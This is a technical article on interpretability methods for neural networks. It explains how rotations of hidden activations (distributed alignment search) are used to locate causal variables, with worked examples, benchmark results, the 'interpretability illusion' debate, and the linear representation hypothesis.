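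Others have used the same invariance to store models in fewer bits. QuaRot does this with 4-bit numbers, and *GLF-Q* (2026) extends it to transformers that process images. Rounding is harder when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, because the large ones set the scale and the small ones are rounded to zero. A rotation spreads the large values over all coordinates. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) reports that rotating the stream of a translation model improved its signal-to-noise ratio under 8-bit rounding by about 11 decibels, and that the output, which had been garbled, then matched the reference translation. So two networks that are identical in exact arithmetic can behave very differently after rounding, because trained models don't spread their activations evenly over the coordinates.

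### Privileged bases

A set of axes is a privileged basis if the architecture or training makes those axes special. The neurons of a ReLU layer form one. By the argument above, the coordinates of the residual stream should not form one, but researchers had observed "outlier" coordinates up to 20 times as large as any other.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated the cause at the AI company Anthropic, using a model with 200 million parameters. Its stream had 1,280 coordinates, of which 20 to 60 in a typical layer showed outliers. To avoid depending on an arbitrary threshold, they measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a hidden vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far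 above that. When they looked at the same activations in randomly rotated coordinates, it was almost exactly 3. (A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the basis is neutral, because the features themselves could be Gaussian.)

They then went through the suspects:

- **LayerNorm.** They replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single learned scale, which treats all rotations alike. The tails stayed heavy and if anything got heavier.
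- **Rounding in the forward pass.** They rotated the weights of the trained model. The loss barely moved, by less than it varies between training runs with different random starts.
- **Rounding during training.** They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks. It learned as well as the original. Its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used for computing. When every read and write had a different rotation, the tails nearly vanished there too.

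By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the algorithm that trained the model, but they said that they had not proved it. Adam keeps a running estimate of the size of each weight's gradient and divides that weight's update by it. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Adam's first step is in the direction (−1, −1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), only the first weight moves, and the step is straight against the gradient. Plain gradient descent moves straight against the gradient in both cases.

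Later evidence mostly supports them. *S2D* (2026) cites a direct comparison in which models trained with Adam reached an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) above 100, while models trained with gradient descent stayed much lower. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that, in a simple classification problem, even a small rotation of the data changes which solution adaptive methods like Adam find.

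*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested the mechanism inside attention blocks, which have their own rotation symmetry. An attention head compares tokens using two matrices, W_Q and W_K, and only the product W_QᵀW_K affects the comparison, so rotating both matrices together doesn't change it. Singh made pairs of small transformers that differed only by such rotations and trained both models in each pair on the same data in the same order. Under gradient descent, the paired models stayed together up to rounding error. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than pairs that differed by a tiny random perturbation, and by the end of training their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%. The experiment shows that Adam breaks a symmetry of the architecture, but not that this causes the outliers in the residual stream.

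Adam probably doesn't fully explain the size of the outliers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, kept Adam (in its AdamW variant) but removed the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable. Outliers shrank greatly, and the model learned equally fast. Switching to an optimizer that rescales updates in rotated coordinates, rather than weight by weight, also reduced them. Yet outliers appeared with every normalisation they tried, including an RMSNorm with no learned scales. That version treats all directions alike, so it cannot be what selects the coordinate axes. I think these results fit an explanation with two causes, in which normalisation lets some directions grow very large and Adam pulls those directions towards the axes.

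### Where concepts can lie

ReLU makes the neuron axes special, and there is some evidence that concepts tend to line up with them. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in an image classifier responded to a recognisable visual concept, then rotated the layer and counted again. In a standard network with ReLU at that layer, the count fell as they rotated further from the neuron axes. The count didn't fall in a version without that ReLU, and it rose in another architecture that also had no ReLU there. But a neuron axis need not represent a single concept, even in a network with ReLU, as we saw with the hierarchical equality network.

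In the residual stream, the architecture offers no such starting point, and separately trained models seem to use different coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained sparse autoencoders on one copy of a small language model, Pythia-70m, and applied them to copies trained from other random initializations. The autoencoders reconstructed the other copies' activations worse than a constant guess would, but after a single fitted rotation they worked nearly as well as on their own model. McCann concludes that the copies differ by an essentially random rotation, based on the fitted rotations' distance from the identity and their eigenvalues. Neither test distinguishes well between a random rotation and a random reordering of the coordinates, which is about as far from the identity and has eigenvalues spread almost as evenly. The result is therefore compatible with the partial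 alignment with axes that Adam seems to cause.

Although the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, the directions in a given model aren't interchangeable, because each has a particular relation to the weights that read it. The symmetry preserves these relations by rotating every matrix that touches the stream at once, which keeps the angles between what one block writes and what another reads. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) rotated only part of the computation, the vectors that attention mixes between tokens. In 12-layer models, turning these vectors by 10 degrees towards the directions from which the model reads its answer did 64 times as much damage as random rotations of the same size.

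The rotation symmetry also doesn't imply that a rotation is enough to separate a model's concepts. If a transformer packs several features into one direction of its stream, like digits in a number, every rotated version of the transformer does too. Given the symmetry, researchers should not favour the stream's original axes over rotated ones, but they need other evidence, such as the effects of interventions, to find the right rotation.

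## Rotations learned from interventions

Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses interchange interventions to learn a rotation. DAS trains the rotation until swaps in the rotated coordinates have the effects that a given algorithm predicts, so it can only test algorithms that someone has already thought of.

### How the search works

The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number k of rotated coordinates to reserve for each variable. The network's weights stay frozen, and training changes only an orthogonal matrix R. For an algorithm with one intermediate variable, a training step goes like this:

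1. Pick a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base with its variable set to the value it takes on the source, and note the output.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the hidden vectors, h_b for the base and h_s for the source.
3. Multiply both vectors by R.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation from there.
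6. Compare the network's output with the output noted in step 1, and adjust R to bring the two closer.

Steps 3 to 5 replace the base's hidden vector with

h′ = R⁻¹(P·R·h_s + (I − P)·R·h_b)

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I is the identity matrix. If the algorithm has two variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and its own source input. Nobody has to label the hidden vectors, because the algorithm supplies the output that should follow each swap.

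IIA itself can't guide the training. It only counts right and wrong answers, so a slight turn of R usually leaves it unchanged. Geiger and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy instead:

L(R) = −Σ log p_R(y*)

Here y* is the algorithm's output after the swap, p_R(y*) is the probability that the network gives to that output after its own swap, and the sum runs over the sampled combinations of inputs. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, and a probability of 1 adds 0.

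In the AND network with unrotated axes, swapping the first input from (True, True) into (False, True) left the sum at 1.54, short of the 1.8 needed for the correct answer. Rotating the axes by 10 degrees gives 1.74, and rotating them by 20 degrees gives 1.88. Because the sum changes smoothly with the angle, we can use its gradient to improve the rotation even while the answer is still wrong. Any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gives the correct answer for every swap of the first input, so even in this tiny network a perfect IIA doesn't determine the direction exactly.

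### Why the matrix is orthogonal

The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so R⁻¹ in the formula is Rᵀ. Training therefore requires no matrix inversion, and R can't approach a matrix that has no inverse. Orthogonal matrices also preserve lengths, which, as Geiger and colleagues put it, keeps the search about rotation rather than scaling.

There is a further benefit. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the k directions that the swap targets. For an orthogonal R, the formula simplifies to

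h′ = h_b + VVᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The product VVᵀ orthogonally projects the difference between the two hidden vectors onto the chosen subspace. An orthogonal projection never makes a vector longer, so the swap moves the base no further than its distance from the source. With a general invertible matrix, the swap can move the base further than that. Rotating the axes within the subspace leaves VVᵀ unchanged, so DAS identifies subspaces but not individual axes within them.

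The rotation matrix has d² entries for a hidden vector of length d, or about 260,000 for d = 512. Geiger and colleagues calculate that rotating all the token vectors of a small language model together would take about 15 billion entries. They point out that one could train only the directions that the swap needs, which means about a thousand numbers for two directions in 512 dimensions. They acknowledge that a rotation will not be enough if the network stores a variable on a curved surface, where a reversible non-linear map might do better.

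### The hierarchical equality network

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on networks with three ReLU layers that solve hierarchical equality without error, including on objects not seen in training. For the tree algorithm, they trained the rotation on 640,000 examples of swaps. The table gives the IIA when each equality variable has its own subspace.

| Neurons per layer | Coordinates per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
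|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Best group of neighbouring neurons | – | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | – | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The DAS scores are the best of three training runs, measured on the training data. In the first layer, two coordinates per variable are enough to score 0.97 in the smaller network. With eight per variable, the two subspaces fill the whole 16-dimensional space, so the rotation only has to split that space into two halves. Finding the right halves is still not trivial, since neuron-by-neuron splits fail. The scores fall towards chance in later layers, probably because the network has by then combined the two comparisons into the answer, so a swap can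 no longer change one comparison without changing the other.

A rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, scored poorly under the same method, with no layer above 0.55. This is evidence that DAS can't fit just any algorithm to a network of this size.

A low score is harder to interpret. An alignment for both comparisons contains an alignment for the left one, which should score close to 1.00 by itself. But when Geiger and colleagues trained a rotation for the left comparison alone, the best score in the smaller network was 0.90. Training must have failed to find the best rotation, so the IIA from DAS is a lower bound on the best IIA a rotation can achieve.

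To test what the subspace for the left comparison contains, they then trained a second rotation inside it to isolate the first object's identity. This rotation scored 0.51, about chance, so the subspace seems to encode the relation between the two objects but not their identities.

The same check had a different outcome in BERT, an older language model, trained here to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, as when "taxi" becomes "car". DAS found a 256-coordinate subspace for each of two variables, whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the first of the differing words implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But inside the subspace for word implication, a second rotation isolated the identity of a single word with an IIA of 0.98. So the subspace stored the two words, and the relation between them still had to be computed.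 A perfect IIA therefore shows that a subspace carries enough information to fill the variable's role, but not that the network has already computed the variable there.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. No rotation raised the IIA in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take the experiment as a check that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure, though the result for large layers suggests that this becomes less certain as networks grow.

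### Scaling up to a language model

DAS requires a separate search for every subspace size that a researcher wants to try, and a hidden vector of 1,024 numbers has 1,024 possible sizes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Each variable gets the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Coordinate number i takes a mixture of source and base values, with the source's share given by

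m_i = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) · sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

The share is close to 1 well inside the boundaries and close to 0 well outside them. Because it changes gradually, gradient descent can move the boundaries. The parameter β shrinks during training, which makes the boundaries sharper. For the final test, every share is set to exactly 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each prompt contains a lower price, an upper price and an instruction to answer yes only if an item's price lies between them. Alpaca answers 85% of these prompts correctly. The researchers wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly and looked for each in seven of the model's 32 layers.

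| Intermediate variable or variables | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds, as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check the bounds fit Alpaca about as well as its accuracy allows. They are compatible, because the first leaves out one of the second's variables. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5–10% of the hidden vector. The other two algorithms did only somewhat better than a random rotation.

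The transfer tests are more convincing than the scores. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the lower-bound variable with the fixed bounds $5.49 and $8.49, then applied it without retraining to the bounds $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 before and 0.95 after. For the two-variable algorithm, the IIA stayed at 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". A rotation that only pushed the model towards the word "Yes" would have failed the "True" and "False" test.

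They also tried a randomly initialised model of the same size. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69 in its first layer, barely above the 0.66 that comes from always giving the most frequent answer. It could also find subspaces that made the random model output "dog" and "give". In both cases, the IIA fell to zero in the transfer tests. So a rotation can exploit accidental structure in a large network, but here testing on new prompts was enough to reveal this.

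### How learned rotations compare with other methods

The developers of DAS ran these experiments on tasks they chose themselves. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same tasks and models, though it isn't a fully independent test either, because Geiger, one of the DAS developers, is a joint first author. In one half of the benchmark, methods must find a given variable in a language model's hidden vectors, and they are usually scored by IIA on inputs that the model answers correctly.

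One variable is the carry in two-digit addition. The base might be 17 + 25, where the ones digits carry a one, and the source 30 + 47, where they don't. If a subspace holds the carry, replacing its value with the source's should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. In the multiple-choice tasks, one variable is the right answer's position in the list and another is the letter beside it. Mueller and colleagues tell these apart with sources that change both the order and the letters. Swapping in the source's position should make the model give the base's letter at that position, whereas swapping in the source's letter should make it give that letter.

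The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B. The first number is the average IIA over all layers and the second is the IIA at the best layer. The neuron and sparse-autoencoder methods also learn from the algorithm's predictions, but only to select among existing coordinates. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on the benchmark, and the figures for cities and the colour quiz come from their paper, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

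| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| Country of a city | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Answer position, colour quiz | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.65 |
| Answer position, school science | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.67 |
| Carry in addition | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.55 |

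DAS leads in every row, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that it is the best of the methods they tried and that the features of sparse autoencoders are no better than neurons. Outside these rows, however, DAS reached only 0.35 at the best layer on the carry in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.43 for selected neurons. Neither score suggests that either method found a carry variable, and the model itself answers only 65% of the additions correctly.

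A high score at one layer can also be weak evidence that the rotation is good. In the colour quiz, swapping Llama's entire hidden vector, with no rotation, scores 1.00 for the answer letter at the best layer, presumably because that layer holds the finished answer and little else that affects the output. The average over layers is more informative here (0.94 for DAS and 0.77 for the whole vector) because in other layers a method has to separate the letter from the position.

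One team in the competition extended DAS with non-linear functions. The simpler version of this method raised the average score for the continent variable from 0.75 to 0.84 and for the country variable from 0.58 to 0.70, but scored 0.53 on the carry, about the same as DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't contain, so they leave open whether plain rotations had missed something in the model.

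### The charge of illusion

In every study so far, the evidence for a subspace is that swapping it changes the output as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can happen even when the network normally uses a different subspace. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

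H₁ = x, H₂ = 0, H₃ = x, output = 0·H₁ + 2·H₂ + 1·H₃

H₁ is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. H₂ is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. In normal running, H₃ carries the input's value to the output. The table shows the results of swapping ("patching") different parts of the hidden vector when the base input is 1 and the source input is 3.

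| Run | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch H₃ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch H₁ and H₂ completely | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row follows from the formula for a swap. The source and base differ by (2, 0, 2), whose projection onto the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (1, 1, 0). Adding this to the base gives (2, 1, 1). The difference along the direction comes entirely from H₁, but the patch spreads it over H₁ and H₂. The change in H₂ raises the output by 2. The output is the same as if the patched direction carried x, even though H₃ keeps its old value.

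Makelov and colleagues expect the same problem inside transformers, where an MLP block computes a vector of neuron activations and then compresses it. In GPT-2 Small, the block compresses 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on its output. Any of these can serve as H₁. To detect the problem, they remove the ineffective part of a learned direction and patch along what remains. If the patch loses most of its effect, they suspect an illusion.

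Makelov and colleagues tried this on a task where GPT-2 reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something to somebody, and must complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 passes on which of the two names came first, that later layers use this signal, and that the MLP block in between contributes little. They trained one DAS direction in that MLP block and another in the residual stream. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

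| Patch | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the small network. Patching this direction helps even though patching all of the block's activations doesn't, and most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that doesn't change the block's output. The residual-stream direction passes the same test, which supports the paper's claim that rotations are less likely to mislead in the residual stream.

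### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue in part that the three-unit network has more than one correct description. If we rotate the plane of H₁ and H₂ by 45 degrees, the supposedly illusory direction contributes x to the output, a second coordinate contributes −x, which cancels it, and H₃ contributes another x. No coordinate is then dormant or disconnected. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels in their example are artificial for this reason.

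They reply in advance that real transformers are different, because such a re-description would have to mix an MLP block with the residual stream, which are separate components. It would also mean that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel exactly, which they find implausible. The argument has some force, because the architecture fixes the boundaries between components even where it doesn't fix the coordinates within them, and a block that changes nothing when we swap it whole is unlikely to be where the model stores a variable. But it concerns which description is more natural, and swaps along the direction itself can't settle that.

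Wu and colleagues also try to show that H₃, the plainly legitimate direction, fails the test for illusions. Removing its ineffective part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along this vector, only 20% of the effect remains, so with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. However, they leave the vector at its reduced length of 0.45, whereas patching a subspace requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the same patch gives an output of exactly 5, so H₃ passes, contrary to the claim in a footnote of the reply that rescaling would make it look worse.

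This correction doesn't fix the test in the small network, because (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes it too. The network has a single output, which depends only on the hidden vector's component along (0, 2, 1). Removing the ineffective part of almost any direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and patching along that direction always reproduces the source's output. The test can distinguish between directions only in larger networks such as GPT-2, where an MLP block outputs 768 numbers.

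The small network also shows how little the DAS loss constrains the answer. Patching along a direction (v₁, v₂, v₃) of length 1 reproduces the source's output for every pair of inputs exactly when

(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) = 1

H₃, (1, 1, 0)/√2 and infinitely many other directions satisfy this. They all have an IIA of 1, so which one DAS returns depends on where training starts. Only one of them, (1, 0, 1)/√2, is the direction along which the input moves the hidden vector. Patching it turns the base state (1, 0, 1) into (3, 0, 3), the complete source state. Patching H₃ instead produces (1, 0, 3), which no input produces. If we call a patch misleading whenever it leaves the range of normal activations, then H₃ is misleading too.

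The reply is stronger on the experiments with GPT-2. Wu and colleagues count a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they warn that the other measure can exaggerate effects. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference but has no visible effect. GPT-2, however, starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and halving the preference on the logarithmic scale would lower them to about 6 to 1. The MLP direction therefore has a real effect on the model, even though it rarely changes the answer.

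Makelov and colleagues also reported illusions in factual recall, where they trained a separate direction on each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce one known answer, so it is consistent with an algorithm that always returns that answer. They recommend their own practice of training DAS on many examples and testing it on others. They repeated the experiment with the two names this way, using 200 training pairs and testing on a held-out sentence template. The IIA was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, close to the original results.

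Both groups locate the signal in the residual stream, and a researcher who looked only at IIA would have dismissed the MLP direction. Such directions won't always have a low IIA, however. In the three-unit network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 scores 100% on both old and new inputs. Researchers can still distinguish it because patching H₁ and H₂ completely has no effect, and they can make the same comparison for any component of a transformer.

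## The linear representation hypothesis and whether it makes rotations sufficient

DAS searches only among rotations, so it misses any variable that a network stores in a form no rotation can separate. The main reason to expect this to be rare is the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), roughly the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden vectors. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues write that rotations "should be sufficient" as translations if the hypothesis is correct, and that some features will need non-linear translations if it isn't. They don't derive either claim, and they worry that the hypothesis is "too restrictive" for a theory to assume. Both claims depend on which version of the hypothesis one means, and the first also requires conditions that the hypothesis doesn't include.

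### Several hypotheses under one name

The idea owes much of its popularity to word vectors. In 2013, researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives about the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman", so adding one fixed vector roughly turns male words into female ones. How well this works depends on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but less than 30% in a larger collection. They count 16 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023, and 612 by December 2025. They trace the term's current use to Elhage, Hume and others, who wrote in 2022 that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

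That sentence doesn't say how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, therefore distinguished a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version has plenty of support, since researchers have found directions for gender, sentiment and the latitude of places, among others. But Lee and colleagues doubt that it counts as a hypothesis. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but a defender of the weak version can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some".

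The sentence also leaves open whether a feature must have a single direction or may have several. Olah's *What is a Linear Representation* (2024) distinguishes being linear from being one-dimensional. For example, it takes about three numbers to specify a colour, so a network might reserve a three-dimensional subspace for colour and represent each colour as a point there. Whether features may have several dimensions affects how one classifies the circles on which some language models place the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported these circles, and the disagreement about them concerns the meaning of "linear" rather than the models. Lee and colleagues list them as counterexamples to the strong LRH. Yao, Li and Liu, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), consider them compatible with linearity because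 an invertible linear map takes planes to planes, just as it takes lines to lines.

Even for a single direction, there are different things one could mean. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three:

- **Subspace.** The differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and all similar pairs are parallel.
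- **Measurement.** A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a concept, can read the concept's value.
- **Intervention.** Adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

A probe shows that a hidden vector contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming linearity should specify whether the claim is about what the vector contains or what the network uses, and should also name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Under this scheme, a successful DAS experiment supports a claim about the network's use of one variable at one layer.

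Whether a feature looks linear can depend on how it is defined. Linear probes for black and white discs in a network trained on records of the board game Othello were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence for a non-linear code. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. So if no rotation finds a variable, the algorithm may have the wrong variable.

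### From linear subspaces to a rotation

Suppose that an algorithm has variables X₁, …, Xₙ and that the hidden vector h has d coordinates. A rotation can separate the variables if three premises hold:

1. The value of each variable Xᵢ depends only on the projection of h onto some linear subspace Sᵢ.
2. The subspaces of different variables are orthogonal.
3. The dimensions of the subspaces add up to at most d.

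We build the rotation by choosing perpendicular unit vectors that span S₁, doing the same for every other subspace, and adding further perpendicular unit vectors until there are d in total. Premise 2 ensures that vectors from different subspaces are perpendicular, and premise 3 ensures that the subspaces contribute at most d vectors. The d vectors form the rows of an orthogonal matrix R. The first dim(S₁) coordinates of Rh give the projection of h onto S₁, the next dim(S₂) give its projection onto S₂, and so on. The alignment assigns each variable its own block of coordinates and discards the rest, and premise 1 supplies the map from each block to the variable's value.

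The swaps then do what they should. Let Pᵢ be the orthogonal projection onto Sᵢ. As in DAS, swapping the first variable turns the base vector h_b into

h′ = h_b + P₁(h_s − h_b)

where h_s is the source vector. Projecting twice onto S₁ is the same as projecting once, so P₁h′ = P₁h_s, and the first variable takes its value from the source. For the second variable, P₂P₁ = 0 because the subspaces are orthogonal, so P₂h′ = P₂h_b, and it keeps its value from the base.

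Premise 3 follows from premise 2, since a d-dimensional space can't contain more than d mutually perpendicular directions. But the two can fail for different reasons. If the subspaces are linearly independent but not perpendicular, an invertible linear map can make them perpendicular, but no such map can add dimensions if there are too few.

The three premises guarantee that each variable can be set separately, but not that the rest of the network uses the variables as the algorithm does. A circuit in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows how a variable can be readable without being used that way. The circuit solves a version of hierarchical equality in which the objects are bits. One variable, D₁, is 1 if the first pair matches. Another, D₂, is the final answer, which the output copies. No variable records whether the second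 pair matches, but that pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. The map that keeps D₁ and replaces D₂ with whether the two are equal is a bijection, and it translates the circuit into the tree algorithm.

If we treat the two bits as coordinates, each variable of the tree algorithm can be read along one direction. The first variable is D₁ itself, and the second depends only on D₁ − D₂, which is 0 if the second pair matches and 1 or −1 if it doesn't. These directions aren't orthogonal, but making them orthogonal wouldn't help, because no linear map passes the swaps for the first comparison. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the second pair matches in the base, so swapping in the source's first comparison should raise the answer, D₂, from 0 to 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the second pair doesn't match in the base, so the same swap should lower D₂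 from 1 to 0. The source minus the base is (1, 0) in both cases, so a linear method adds the same vector to both bases and can't raise D₂ in one case and lower it in the other.

A non-linear translation succeeds where every linear one fails. It is still debatable whether this circuit runs the tree algorithm, because the translation itself computes whether the second pair matches by comparing two bits that the circuit never compares.

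### Features at an angle

The LRH, in any of the versions above, doesn't say that the directions of different concepts are perpendicular. Suppose a network stores two quantities, a and b, along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its hidden vector is

(x, y) = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b)

and solving for the two quantities gives

a = x − 0.75y and b = 1.25y

Each quantity has its own direction, and we can recover each one exactly with a weighted sum. But if we raise b from 0 to 1 by changing only y, from 0 to 0.8, then a falls by 0.6. To keep a unchanged, we would also have to raise x by 0.6.

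The trouble is that each quantity has two directions, one along which the network writes it and one along which it can be read.

| Quantity | Written along | Read along |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| b | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |

The reading direction of a is perpendicular to the writing direction of b, so adding a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) changes b without affecting a. Likewise, the reading direction of b is perpendicular to the writing direction of a. A rotation uses the same axis to read and write each quantity. If the two writing directions were perpendicular, they would coincide with the reading directions, and a rotation could isolate both quantities. They are not perpendicular here, so no rotation can. The invertible matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) isolates both exactly.

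Yao and colleagues make the same distinction between steering vectors, which one adds to a hidden vector, and probes, which one uses to read it. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. For a rotation, (A⁻¹)ᵀ equals A, so both change in the same way. Both are lists of d numbers, so researchers often compare them or use one in place of the other. This is safe only if ordinary lengths and angles are meaningful in that part of the network.

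Quantities that are only ever 0 or 1 leave more slack. Suppose the rest of the network treats a as 1 when its reading exceeds 0.5, and does the same for b. Take the perpendicular axes (3, −1)/√10 and (1, 3)/√10, each of which lies halfway between the writing and reading directions of one quantity. A swap along the first axis changes the reading of a by

1.125·(difference in a) + 0.375·(difference in b)

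where each difference is the source's value minus the base's. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, for example, a should stay at 1 and ends up at 0.625, which is wrong but still above the threshold. In fact neither a nor b lands on the wrong side for any base and source, and the same holds for swaps along the second axis. This rotation therefore has an IIA of 1.00 for any algorithm that computes its output from the two bits, even though the features are only 53 degrees apart. The compromise works for any pair of directions between 45 and 90 degrees apart. Orthogonality is thus a sufficient condition for a rotation to succeed but not a necessary one, and a perfect IIA doesn't show that a network's features are orthogonal.

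### Redefining the right angle

Park and colleagues suggest a different repair. Instead of straightening the features, they change the definition of "perpendicular". Their starting point is the last step of a language model, which multiplies a vector λ(x) for the context x by a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

If we replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x), for any invertible matrix A, the products and hence the probabilities stay the same. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it gives no reason to think ordinary angles between the vectors are meaningful.

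Park and colleagues choose a geometry based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language (English or French) and gender (male or female) are separable because every combination has a word ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English versus French and English versus Russian are not separable, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is a rule for multiplying vectors that gives zero for any two separable concepts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) rightly presents this zero product as an assumption in addition to linearity.

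For the quantities a and b, one such rule is

⟨p, q⟩ = p₁q₁ − 0.75(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁) + 2.125p₂q₂

The product of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is then 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so the two directions are perpendicular in the new geometry. But applying this rule is the same as multiplying both vectors by the matrix that isolated a and b, then taking the ordinary inner product. Any set of linearly independent directions can be made perpendicular this way. So if one may choose the inner product freely, the claim that rotations are sufficient is equivalent to the claim that invertible linear maps are sufficient.

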